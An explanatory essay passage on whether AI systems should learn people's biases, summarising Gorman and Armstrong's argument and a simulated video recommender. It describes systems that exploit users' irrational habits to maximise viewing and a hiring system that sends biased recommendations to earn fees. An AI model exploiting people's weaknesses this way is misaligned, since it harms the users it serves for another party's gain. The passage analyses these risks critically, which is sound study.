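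An agent that learned from these judgments would drop some stereotypes and keep those that people find believable. A user may not want even an accurate generalisation applied to them. A woman may be content for an agent to know that women on average worry more about strangers, but still want it to ask whether she does. Alexander and colleagues suggest asking people whether they would want an agent to decide for them on the basis of their race. That is a better question than whether a difference seems realistic, because it is about what should count in a decision about the person answering.

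### Is it safer for a system not to know people's biases?

Several of these remedies require a system to learn how people go wrong. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this knowledge is dangerous, and that it is better for a system to learn preferences directly. A system with its own goals that knows only what people want has to offer them something they want to get its way, whereas one that knows only their biases can exploit them and give nothing back. For instance, a recruitment agency's system that earned a fee for each hire could send the manager white applicants because it had learned that they got higher ratings.

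A simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day illustrates the argument. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit irrational habits. ΔR is the video's distance from the user's preferences, and Δp is its distance from the user's weaknesses.

probability of watching to the end = e^(−ΔR² − Δp²)

value to the user of watching = 10 − 100ΔR²

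A recommender that knew everything about the user and tried only to get videos watched succeeded about 77 percent of the time, but left the user with an average value of −2.4, where doing something else is worth 0. One that always chose the video the user would like best got it watched only 46 percent of the time, but the user's average value was about +3. Among recommenders that tried to maximise viewing, the one that began with knowledge of preferences did the least harm.

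Much of this result follows from the equations. Preferences and weaknesses have identical effects on whether the user watches, but only preferences affect the value of watching, so a recommender that starts with knowledge of preferences will choose better videos than one that starts with knowledge of weaknesses. Whether users lose overall also depends on an arbitrary number. Changing the 10 to 20, which means that users' alternatives to watching are less worthwhile, would raise the −2.4 to about +5.3, because users would gain 10 more points from each of the 77 percent of videos they finish.

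The advantage of knowing preferences is also temporary. As that recommender observes what the user watches, it learns the user's weaknesses and begins to exploit them, and all the recommenders that maximise viewing end up near −2.4. Gorman and Armstrong point out that preferences, biases and behaviour are connected, so learning about one gives information about the others. An AI system that had the ratings and knew the hiring manager wanted race ignored could work out the half-point bias by subtraction. Hiding the bias from it would mean hiding the manager's decisions too.

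In the simulation, the recommender's objective matters more than its knowledge. The recommender that served users best chose by their preferences alone, and also telling it their weaknesses would not have changed its choices. In hiring, a system working for the manager could put knowledge of the manager's bias to good use by offering anonymous files, or by pointing out the half point and asking whether it should be there. The argument is strongest for systems whose goals conflict with their users', such as a recommender that a company pays to maximise viewing, and for systems whose goals nobody has been able to check. When such a system has a detailed model of people's biases, there is reason for more caution about how it may use that model.
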